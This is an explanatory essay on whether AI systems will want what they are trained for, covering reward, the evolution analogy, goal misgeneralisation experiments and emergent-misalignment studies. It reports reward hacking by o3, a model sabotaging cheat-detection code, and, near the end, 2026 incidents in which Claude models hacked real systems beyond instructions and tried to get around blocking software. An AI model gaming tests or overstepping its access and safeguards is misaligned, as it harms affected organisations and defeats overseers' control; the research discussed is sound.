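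Sutton conceded part of this in the interview. When Patel mentioned models that solve Olympiad problems, Sutton said that models can have a goal in mathematics and that developers in some way give it to them. He maintained that the physical world is different because a system has to learn the consequences of its actions there. But a coding agent that runs a program and gets an error message also experiences the consequences of its actions, and developers reward such agents for programs that work. The claim that language models only imitate may describe a pretrained model, but it doesn't describe the agents that companies sell.

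Karpathy's later essay, *The space of minds*, gives a more accurate account of the difference. He contrasts the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Natural selection gave animals fear, anger, and strong drives for power and status. Language models are shaped by imitating text, reinforcement learning on tasks, and companies' tests of which version keeps more users coming back. He concludes that people who think of AI as an animal will misunderstand it.

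That advice is good but not especially comforting. By Karpathy's own account, training on tasks makes a model guess what the task is really testing and try to collect the reward, and pressure to please users makes it flatter them. METR saw an example of the first problem in 2025, when it asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. The model's solution found the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned it. It also disabled a step that METR needed to measure the time. Cheating of this kind is unlike anything an animal would do, but it still leaves the user with a program that doesn't work.

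### Brains with built-in rewards

Sutton wants to build something more like an animal. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, describe their new company, Oak Lab, which aims to make agents that learn continually from their own experience. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work on AI safety, thinks systems roughly like these would be more dangerous than language models.

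Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. It contains little useful knowledge at birth and learns to predict the world and to plan. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its circuits are largely innate and supply the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. For example, they make sugar pleasant and pain unpleasant, and Byrnes thinks they also give most people some concern for others and a wish for approval.

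In reply to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes said that evolution mainly designed a learning algorithm and its reward function. He acknowledged that others disagree. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for instance, puts less weight on learning within a lifetime. The small size of the genome supports Byrnes's view, because DNA could not list everything an adult knows. A newborn zebra's ability to run is harder for him to explain, although the brainstem could contain innate circuits for running. And if dopamine signals more than reward prediction errors, as some recent experiments suggest, his account of how the steering subsystem trains the rest of the brain would need more detail.

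Byrnes argues that copying only the learning subsystem would be dangerous because the engineer would have to write a reward function to replace the steering subsystem. Nobody knows how the human brain produces compassion, so nobody knows how to write a reward function that does the same. Developers would probably choose something easier to measure, such as profit or user approval. A system that plans well and learns continually from such a reward would keep getting better at obtaining it, and would care about people only when that helped. He compares the likely result to a ruthless sociopath.

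Byrnes argues that language models partly avoid this problem because pretraining turns observed behaviour directly into the model's own behaviour. A model trained on polite letters writes polite letters, whereas a child who sees someone being polite copies it only if they have some reason to want to, such as admiring the person. Byrnes therefore sees imitation, which Sutton considers the great weakness of language models, as one of the main things that make them safer.

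### Does a system want its reward?

Some arguments that AI is dangerous assume that an AI trained on reward will want reward, and would seize control of the computer that issues it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejected this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, its network is processing information about the rubbish and the bin, not the button. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, so the robot may come to pursue clean rooms, or may just pick things up out of habit.

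In R1-Zero's training rule, for example, reward is only a multiplier in the update, and the network need not receive it as an input or represent it. Human behaviour also supports Turner. Most people know that heroin would be intensely rewarding, and they avoid it for that reason, because they care about their families and work and don't want a drug to change that.

Turner's argument shows that "the system wants reward" doesn't follow from "training used reward". But the system may still not want what its developers intended. If cheating on a test sometimes earns a reward, training will strengthen the computations that led to the cheating, whether or not the model has any concept of reward. A capable model could also learn what reward is and aim for it. Turner thought this was unlikely by default, but did not rule it out.

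Byrnes agrees with much of this. In the same 2023 reply, he wrote that a model trained with a reward function will not necessarily have the explicit goal of maximising it, or even know what it is. The two differ more over how far a system's aims would drift towards its reward as it keeps learning. A robot that accidentally presses its own button would get a reward and be more likely to press it again. Turner can answer that a robot which already cares about clean rooms might foresee this and avoid the button, as people avoid heroin. That answer requires the robot to have the right aims, and enough foresight to protect them, before it discovers the button.

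### Raising an AI like a child

The gap between human and machine learning matters most for the hope that people could raise an AI well by treating it kindly and setting a good example, as they do with children. If Byrnes is right, a good upbringing works on children largely because they have innate circuits that make them care about other people. An AI that learns only from rewards has no such circuits unless somebody builds them, so it differs from a child in a critical way. The same difference weakens the fear that such an AI would crave status or revenge as people do, although it could still seek power to get its reward.

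In language models, imitation may substitute for the missing circuits. A model can pick up considerate behaviour from human writing without feeling concern for anyone. Whether that behaviour lasts may depend on how much reinforcement learning follows, and that amount has grown. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had used about as much computing power as pretraining. Computing power is only a rough guide to how much training changes a model's behaviour, and developers can also reward a model for being considerate. But the more a model learns from rewards for completed tasks, the less we can predict its behaviour from its training on human writing.

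## Does human evolution show that AIs will not want what they are trained to want?

Developers who train a model with rewards can see what it does, but several aims could produce the same behaviour. The best-known argument that training will often produce the wrong aim starts from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people who can choose how many children to have often choose two or fewer.

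### The argument and its history

The argument has six steps:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever increased our ancestors' inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The people it produced want other things, such as sweet food, sex and company, because ancestors who wanted these things usually left more descendants.
3. In new conditions, people go on pursuing these things even when doing so no longer spreads their genes. They have sex with contraception, and they sweeten drinks with sucralose, which provides almost no energy.
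4. So a process that selects for one thing can produce a capable mind that wants something else.
5. Gradient descent also selects for behaviour, and nobody directly chooses the aims that form inside the network.
6. Therefore an AI that developers train to help people may want something else, and may act on it when conditions change.

The argument depends on selection responding to what organisms do, regardless of why they do it. Different sets of wants that lead to the same behaviour in the same conditions spread equally well.

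Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument a technical form. They considered networks that learn to search through possible plans for one that scores well on some objective, and asked how this learned objective could differ from the one used in training. In their toy example, an agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. Two rules describe its reward equally well:

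- 1 for reaching a door, otherwise 0
- 1 for reaching something red, otherwise 0

In these mazes the two rules always give the same reward, so the rewards can't determine which one the agent learns to follow. If developers later put it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might head for the doors or the red objects, with equal skill.

That paper used evolution only as an illustration. Hubinger and colleagues called it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" in a footnote, and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Later writers relied on it much more. In 2022 Nate Soares made it the central comparison of *A central AI alignment problem*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that a burst of new technology, including contraception, had broken the link between what humans want and fitness. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,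 treats misalignment as almost certain rather than merely possible, concluding that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

Yudkowsky and Soares add evidence about people in the book's online supplement, in an answer about why an AI would stray from its training. They point out that sperm banks gave men the chance to have hundreds of children, and that hardly any men took it. They also describe an online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children for a dollar. Of more than 1,500 respondents, about 49% refused. At a price of $10,000, only 30% said they would accept.

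Yudkowsky and Soares value the offer at 21,739 children, a million divided by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the offer is worth about twice as much, or 43,478 children. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers are not typical people and some may have distrusted the superbeing. Still, few critics deny that people want things other than spreading their genes, and they mostly dispute the other steps in the argument.

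### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, rejects the first step. Sotala argues that natural selection favours particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. Suppose a breeder who likes light-coloured moths starts with 100 moths and lets mostly the lighter ones breed. In Sotala's calculation, each copy of the gene for light colouring leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the gene for dark colouring leaves 32.5. It would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness rather than for light colouring.

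In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark peppered moths became common in England when factories blackened the cities, because birds found them harder to see, and light moths took over again when pollution fell. A developer training a network to classify pictures doesn't reverse the criterion in this way. Sotala therefore thinks that evolution is, if anything, weak evidence that AI systems will keep the aims they were trained for.

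Sotala also considers contraception a poor example. People limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before contraception existed, and foragers had fewer children than farmers, whose children were useful workers. Selection gave people separate desires for sex, for children and for looking after children, and people still weigh these against other things much as they always did.

Critics of Sotala reply that each moth colour spread when it helped moths to survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction explain the whole sequence better than either colour does. More importantly, the argument never required people to acquire new wants, because old wants can have very different results in new conditions. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people eradicated smallpox within a few generations of discovering vaccination. Curiosity, compassion and fear of death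 were enough to motivate them, without a newly evolved desire to eradicate disease.

In that discussion, Sotala accepted the weaker claim that an aim suited to its original conditions may have other effects in new ones. The remaining disagreement is over whether to expect a change large enough to make the original purpose unrecognisable.

Sotala's distinction is also relevant to AI, because developers want helpfulness in general but reward particular answers to particular requests. If training reliably produces whatever it rewards, as Sotala suggests, the result depends on how well those rewards match what the developers meant. If graders prefer flattering answers, for example, the model could learn to flatter.

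### Humans are an evolutionary success

Jacob Cannell accepts that fitness is a sensible measure, but argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans do extraordinarily well by it. There are more than 10,000 times as many humans as members of a typical great ape species. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities that other intelligent species built before they died out. Some people, such as nobles who cared about bloodlines, deliberately pursue something close to fitness.

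Readers replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which need not increase the total population. Sotala's essay gives an example from a textbook. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weakens the neighbours and leaves more water for the new trees, so the trees spread. But once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and use energy to grow wood instead of fruit, so each has fewer offspring than the original bushes did. By this relative standard, a couple who could raise six children but choose to raise one are doing badly, however many humans there are.

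Even if total numbers are the right measure, Cannell's point is only partly reassuring. Human numbers grew because the things people want still tended to lead to children. An AI with unintended aims could similarly be good for people while its aims happened to require their help. Cannell agrees that the comparison fails if a single AI suddenly takes over the world. A species contains many individuals with different wants, and those who want children have more of them, so selection can partly correct the mismatch over many generations. Selection could not make this correction if one system with the wrong aims already controlled everything.

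### Two people or one trained system?

The evolution argument treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, when a finished system is put to use. Quintin Pope objects, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, that no modern person learned anything in the ancestral environment. Every brain starts learning at birth, from its own experience. A prehistoric hunter and a modern accountant are therefore like two networks with the same design but different training data. Their different behavior is unsurprising, and it does not show what one trained network will do in new conditions.

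Pope thinks developers could easily avoid the failure seen in human evolution. They would repeat it only if they created a learner whose internal rewards did not reflect what people value, gave it vastly more learning than went into designing it, and let it run unsupervised. He compares worrying about this to drawing lessons about car safety from a company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps.

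Pope's objection is strong for beliefs and habits, which people learn during their lives, but weaker for innate rewards. A baby born today likes sugar because liking sugar helped its distant ancestors, so rewards that selection shaped under old conditions still operate in new ones. The AI equivalent is a developer designing a reward for familiar tasks and then using it to train a model on unfamiliar ones. The human example is then mainly a reason to avoid badly chosen rewards. It gives less reason to think that a model trained with a well-chosen reward will want the wrong thing.

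Language models fit the pattern of training and deployment better than people do, because developers train one system and then use that same system in new situations. Pope's objection therefore does not refute the concern about unintended aims, but the evidence for that concern needs to come from AI.

### Concepts that genomes cannot encode

The most important difference between evolution and AI training may be that no early human could have wanted to maximise genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves explain the problem in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. Squirrels needed food in winter before they had brains capable of planning for it, so selection gave them an urge to hide nuts. Similarly, it was much easier for genes to make sugar taste good than to build in a concept of nutrition and connect it to a desire for healthy food.

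Language models already have many of the relevant concepts. The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that a current model can define inclusive genetic fitness and list traits that people might want in an improved dog. Developers can then train a model to act on such concepts, for example by recognising when a distressed user has lost touch with reality and gently correcting the user.

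Developers can also supervise training much more closely than selection controls human learning. Barnett and colleagues argue that selection can affect motives only indirectly, through the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. They consider this closer to how people learn, and give the example of a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest and predictably comes to condemn it too. A summary of Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that selection could not act against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, but developers can create a test case and penalise the wrong response.

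Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained on human data can learn a concept such as kindness without wanting what it describes. Training also leaves the model more than one concept to follow, because an answer that actually helps a user and one that makes the user feel helped will often get the same reward, just as reaching a door and reaching something red did in the maze.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* also uses the small size of the genome to support its own side. It suggests that selection made some people genuinely honest and friendly because the genome had no room for a complete guide to lying, and making people real friends was a simple way to make them look like good friends. A large network has room for many separate ways of seeming friendly, so gradient descent has less need of the simple solution. This is possible, but the paper offers no experiment that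 compares the two processes, and it acknowledges that gradient descent also has some preference for simple solutions.

By the three-step test described earlier, human wants differ from fitness partly because our ancestors had no concept of fitness. That cause is largely absent in language models. But a reward that fits several aims could still lead a model to want something other than the intended aim. Researchers need to study trained models to find out how often this happens.

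### Do the differences affect the conclusion?

Many defenders of the argument accept that evolution and gradient descent differ but deny that this matters. Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* presents this dispute between Doomimir, a pessimist, and Simplicia, an optimist. Doomimir says the differences are irrelevant to the lessons he draws, because evolution is the only known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence. The resulting minds did not want what the process had selected for, and he expects the same from AI training.

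Simplicia agrees that it would be foolish to assume that a model trained on a reward will want that reward, but she denies that this makes the result unpredictable. Natural selection gave very little guidance, since it only determined which genes became more common. Developers can specify the response they want in billions of cases, which rules out many solutions that would pass a vaguer test. She also thinks that intelligent aliens who studied early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir replies that sensible aliens would also predict strange aims in chatbots, because training selects for behavior that seems good to people.

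The two characters are partly defending different conclusions. Doomimir has a good case against the claim that rewarding a behaviour guarantees a matching aim. Humans are a counterexample, and one is enough to refute a guarantee, even though brains differ from neural networks. His prediction that an AI's goals will bear no resemblance to its training objective needs much more support, because closer supervision and better concepts could change the size of the mismatch.

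Soares defends a position between these two. He argues that people obviously do not aim at fitness, since they would not give up their enjoyment of beautiful scenery even for a replacement that served their genes better. They love their children, but most would still love them if the children somehow had no genes. Soares separately claims that if an AI cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness, it would not create a particularly good future. He is probably right that partial overlap is not enough for a system with enormous power. But the human case does not show that an AI's concern for people would be that weak.

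Robin Hanson objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that the same argument would apply to future humans, who will also change through selection and learning. If such processes make later wants impossible to predict, we should expect our own descendants to become strangers who kill anyone weaker than themselves. One reply is that people who value happiness can deliberately raise others who value it, whereas random changes would destroy that value, just as random changes to a car's design would soon ruin its engine. This is a reasonable answer for human descendants, but it also makes deliberate training of AI look more hopeful. How much more hopeful depends on how well developers understand what their training does.

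Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes. AI developers can do these things, which is an advantage if their tests can reveal that a model has the wrong aim. It helps less if the model behaves well in every test but differently in situations that nobody can safely recreate.

### Does the human case add any evidence?

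The researcher Ben Garfinkel has asked whether the observation that people care about more than their genes adds anything to the general argument. Anyone who knows that several aims can fit the same training data already knows that a model may learn the wrong one. Human evolution illustrates this possibility but does not necessarily make it more probable.

The explanation of the human case suggests that it should add little. People could hardly have turned out to want genetic fitness when nobody had the concept, so their failure to want it is unsurprising whatever gradient descent does. In an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI training usually produces unintended aims. If it does, the chance that humans would not want fitness is 95%, and if it does not, the chance is still 90%. Bayes' rule gives

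(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 51%

The human case raises the probability by only about one percentage point. People who think evolution and gradient descent share some deeper tendency would put the two likelihoods further apart, but they would need to explain what that tendency is.

Garfinkel suggested looking at a wider range of human motives, not only at people's failure to want fitness. Violence is an interesting case because selection often acted against it but sometimes favored it. On high estimates, there may have been about one killing for every four human ancestors. Most people now have a strong aversion to killing, even in many situations their ancestors never faced. However, the aversion seems weaker when the method is unfamiliar, such as a drone strike, and a small minority of people hardly have it. Garfinkel found this mildly reassuring overall and gave it about a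 B-minus. Another researcher thought even that was too generous because AI systems learn in such different conditions.

If the analogy captures something deep about training, it should also help predict other facts about AI. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists some candidates. One is that attackers trying to fool AI systems usually stay ahead of defenders, which resembles the arms races common in nature. But researchers can observe this directly in AI and do not need evolution to explain it.

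### Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers have produced something close to Hubinger's maze in real systems. They call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end.

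In another of their experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and the agents mostly went to the gem. They had learned to follow the colour, although following the shape would have earned them the same rewards in training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and received repeated penalties.

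These experiments show that a neural network can learn the wrong goal even when its rewards are correct, so the analogy with human evolution is no longer needed to establish that possibility. They don't show how common the problem is in language models, because the researchers deliberately chose training conditions in which two goals coincided. The remedy was also straightforward once they knew about the problem. In CoinRun, agents missed the coin less often when it was placed randomly in more of the training levels. But developers have to know what to vary, and it is much harder to list everything that coincides with being helpful.

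### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models have since shown a stranger kind of generalisation. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, including some that praised Nazis or called for AI to enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. A later version of the study found rates of up to 50% in a newer model.

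In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had requested it for teaching a computer security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself to produce the result. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and applied it elsewhere.

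*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) found the same effect after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion weights. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponded to morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. Strengthening one such pattern made the model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

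Betley's team chose harmful data on purpose, but a similar effect can arise when developers reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then used reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

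These results count against the assumption that a small flaw in training will have small effects. They also differ from what the evolution argument would lead us to expect. The models behaved like villains from human writing rather than pursuing a strange substitute for their reward, as people pursue sucralose. The same examples also had a different effect when the context suggested a different motive. Barnett and colleagues similarly describe the real misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and antisemitism, as human rather than alien. That matters for prediction, although a model that imitates human malice could still do a great deal of harm.

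Nothing in human evolution obviously corresponds to this. Selection can't reshape a whole personality to match the sort of character who would commit a single bad act. The selective-breeding essay also notes that recent rewards don't usually cause such wild swings in people's values.

### When good training carries over

If bad character can spread from a narrow set of examples, perhaps good character can too. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then placed it in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from behaving well in a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

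Training directly on situations like those in the test worked less well, improving the model's score but not its behaviour in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought that both methods worked. The difference suggests that a model may generalise better from examples that explain why an action is right than from examples that only show the action. However, a result from one company's older models can't establish this for all AI systems.

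Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was judging from the company's experience and did not report a rate measured by experiment, but his team had studied the internal workings of these models.

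The two findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to very different situations, and Lindsey reported that much training does not. Betley's results show that unwanted behavior learned in training can carry over too. So neither "you get what you train for" nor "you don't get what you train for" is a good general rule. The outcome depends on details such as whether the training examples include reasons, what the examples imply about the assistant's motives, and whether they cover a wide enough range of situations.

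### What the analogy establishes

Human evolution shows that selecting for one result can produce a mind that wants another. It cannot show how likely AI training is to do the same, because humans are a single case, their history differs from AI training in ways that affect the mismatch, and our ancestors had no concept of fitness, which would by itself explain much of the human result. For current models, experiments are better evidence. They confirm that training can produce such a mismatch, and they show some of the conditions in which it occurs and sometimes how to prevent it.

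The analogy matters more in arguments about systems far more capable than any researchers can test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a model's present good behaviour to reflect a balance among many drives, which could shift once the model is more intelligent or has more control over its surroundings. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes this concern seriously but is less worried than they are, especially about AI systems of intermediate ability that could help with safety research. Human evolution can't settle that disagreement, because it shows that wants can have new effects when a species gains new powers, but not which wants a language model has.

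More experiments on weaker models will help only if the results still hold for stronger ones. Researchers can check this with each new generation of models by predicting how a type of training will generalise, then testing the prediction. They cannot safely run this check on a model that could escape their control, so they would have to rely on whatever rules had held for earlier models.

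## Can a system without a body or needs have goals?

Anyone who predicts what an AI will want assumes that it can want something. Some biologists and philosophers deny this, arguing that only living things can have goals of their own because only living things have to keep themselves in existence. Others think that a system has a goal if it reliably steers towards some outcome, whatever it is made of.

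### How living things maintain themselves

An organism stays alive only while conditions inside it remain within certain limits. If a person's temperature rises well above 37 °C, sweating cools the body, and if it falls, shivering warms it. The physiologist Walter Cannon named this kind of self-regulation homeostasis in the 1920s. Much of it works by negative feedback, which in its simplest form is

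correction = k × (target − present value)

If the target is 37 °C, k is 0.5 and the temperature is 39 °C, the first correction is −1, which lowers the temperature to 38 °C. The second is −0.5, which lowers it to 37.5 °C.

A thermostat follows much the same rule, so feedback alone can't give animals goals of their own. Biologists who deny that machines have goals point to what happens when regulation fails. If a boiler breaks down, the house gets cold but the thermostat is undamaged. An animal that can't control its temperature dies, and the mechanism that regulated it dies too.

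In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this dependence in more general terms. A cell's chemical reactions make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds those reactions together. Maturana and Varela called such self-production autopoiesis. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars while other companies build and repair the factory. Later writers added that an autopoietic system is precarious, meaning it falls apart unless it keeps taking in energy and materials.

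Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, traces all values back to this precariousness in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Food is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever any observer thinks, because food keeps the cell alive and poison kills it. When a swimming bacterium senses that food is getting scarcer, it changes direction. In animals, a bitter taste can make the animal spit out a berry before the poison kills it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they eliminate a bad action before natural selection eliminates the organism.

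### The case for restricting goals to living things

In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024), the evolutionary biologist Johannes Jaeger builds on autopoiesis, the idea that an organism makes itself. He argues that an organism can therefore set its own goals, whereas someone outside an algorithm has to supply both its goal and the environment in which it runs. Jaeger calls chess a small world because its rules determine every legal move and define winning. An animal in a forest lives in a large world without such rules. Before it can solve a problem, it has to work out which of countless sights and smells matter, which depends on what it needs to stay alive. He concludes that algorithms can imitate agency but are extremely unlikely to achieve it. His argument is strongest on the origin of goals, because a chess program's pursuit of checkmate traces back to what a programmer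 wanted, while a fox hunts to meet its own needs.

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros apply three conditions for agency to language models. An agent must be an individual that its own activity produces and maintains. It must be a source of its interactions with its surroundings, rather than merely respond to them. It must also generate its own norms, by which its actions can succeed or fail. They find that language models fail the first and third conditions and don't fully meet the second. For example, a wrong answer may disappoint the user, but it doesn't violate any norm the model has generated for itself. Barandiaran and Almendros still consider language models more than passive tools, and compare them to a library that talks and can become deeply involved in what people think and intend.

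The finding on the second condition, whether a system starts its own interactions, has held up less well than the others. A chatbot in 2024 mostly waited for questions, but an agent that works for ten hours starts most of its exchanges with the outside world. It still fails the other two conditions, since its work doesn't produce its weights or repair its computer.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that a brain constantly predicts the body's internal state, such as its heart rate, in order to regulate it, and that emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside. He adds that each neuron has to keep itself alive, so a brain's computation is harder to separate from its biology than a program is from a computer. His conclusion is mainly about consciousness, which he thinks probably depends on life, and he stresses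 that intelligence can exist without consciousness. His argument is a good reason to doubt that anything matters to a language model, but it is not a reason to doubt that the model will pursue an outcome.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, distinguish an organism's intrinsic drive from an AI's imposed goal, citing Seth in support. They consider the objection that AI systems also grow, since training shapes them gradually and data centres consume energy somewhat as a body does. They answer that an embryo builds its own body, while training adjusts numbers on existing hardware to reduce a loss set from outside. They add that the hardware has no stake in whether the algorithm survives. In their view, even a machine that maintained itself would not qualify if it relied on ready-made parts and a control system designed by someone else.

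These writers identify a real difference, but they don't show that a goal given from outside isn't a goal. People get many of their goals from parents, employers and advertisers. A soldier who defends a bridge because an officer told him to has a goal, and may die pursuing it. One can reply that he accepts the order because of needs he has as a living being, such as belonging and self-respect. But an enemy who wants to cross the bridge mainly needs to know that he will defend it.

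### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the system will work as its designer intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as having beliefs and goals, and expect it to do whatever would achieve the goals if the beliefs were true. Predicting a chess computer's next move from its circuits or code would take far too long, but anyone who knows chess can predict that it will try to save its queen.

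For Dennett, a system has goals if people can reliably predict its behavior by assuming it has them. It needs no special inner ingredient. One objection is that we could attribute goals to anything, even a lectern, which stays where it is as if it wanted to be there. Dennett replied that assuming the lectern has this goal doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its being heavy and having no motor. On his view, a system has a goal only if assuming the goal makes the system easier to predict.

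A good way to test whether a system has a goal is to put an obstacle in its way. In 1890 the psychologist William James noted that iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go round it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way. Someone who knows what Romeo wants can therefore predict how he will respond to a wall he has never seen. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, formalises a similar idea by defining an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a robot adapts its behaviour to reach a door. If somebody swapped the controls that turn it left and right, it would learn to use the other control, but a wind-up toy would not.

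Critics object that the intentional stance is only a useful fiction, like a weather forecaster's remark that a storm is trying to reach the coast. Dennett answered that describing behavior in terms of goals picks out real patterns that a purely physical description would leave out. A Martian who could predict every atom in a stockbroker's body might not notice that a phone call and a written order were two ways of buying the same shares. A storm has no such range of alternatives, and it doesn't look for another route when a mountain blocks it.

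### Which kind of goal makes an AI dangerous?

In the usual argument that AI is dangerous, an AI acts over many steps to bring about an outcome that conflicts with what people want, and it is capable enough to get past the obstacles they put in its way. This argument involves goals only in the functional sense. A homing missile has no needs and loses nothing if it misses, but a pilot it is chasing has good reason to treat it as though it wants to hit the plane.

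Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that AI has no intrinsic drive and put the probability that it is conscious at about zero, yet they think their view makes the problem of control more serious. They argue that a superintelligence without a living body would be a powerful agent without the ethical restraint that comes from shared vulnerability. Heylighen starts from a very similar premise about life and concludes that we needn't worry about AI overpowering humanity. Since people who agree that AI has no intrinsic drive can reach opposite conclusions about the danger, the lack of drive can't settle the question by itself.

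The biological view still bears on risk in two ways. First, if an AI's goals all come from outside, it is less likely to invent a purpose of its own. The remaining risks are that developers instil goals by mistake, or that the AI pursues a user's goal in harmful ways. Second, an AI's goals may be less persistent than an animal's needs. Hunger comes back every day, whatever else an animal is doing, but an AI's goal might disappear when its instructions change, which researchers can test.

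### Motives in the 2026 incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that provide an unusually direct test of this question. Several Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work.

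The models had a goal in the functional sense. When one approach failed, they tried another, and an observer could have predicted much of what they did by assuming they were trying to complete the exercise. Anthropic later replayed parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, using software that blocked dangerous actions, and the model often tried to get around the blocks.

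Anthropic found no evidence that the models had any goal beyond the assigned task. The models did not coordinate with other AI systems or try to conceal their actions, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness, a readiness to continue a task even when this could cause harm, and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing.

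During its incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified only about 1% of what it encountered as a sign that it was on the real internet. Anthropic revealed the bias by showing the same material, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

A change in what the model wrote also did not always change what it did. Just before the model committed to a harmful plan, Anthropic added evidence that the model's surroundings were real. The model then wrote that they might be real in 88% of trials, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. An explicit statement that it had reached the public internet did stop the original plan, but in 22% of trials the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

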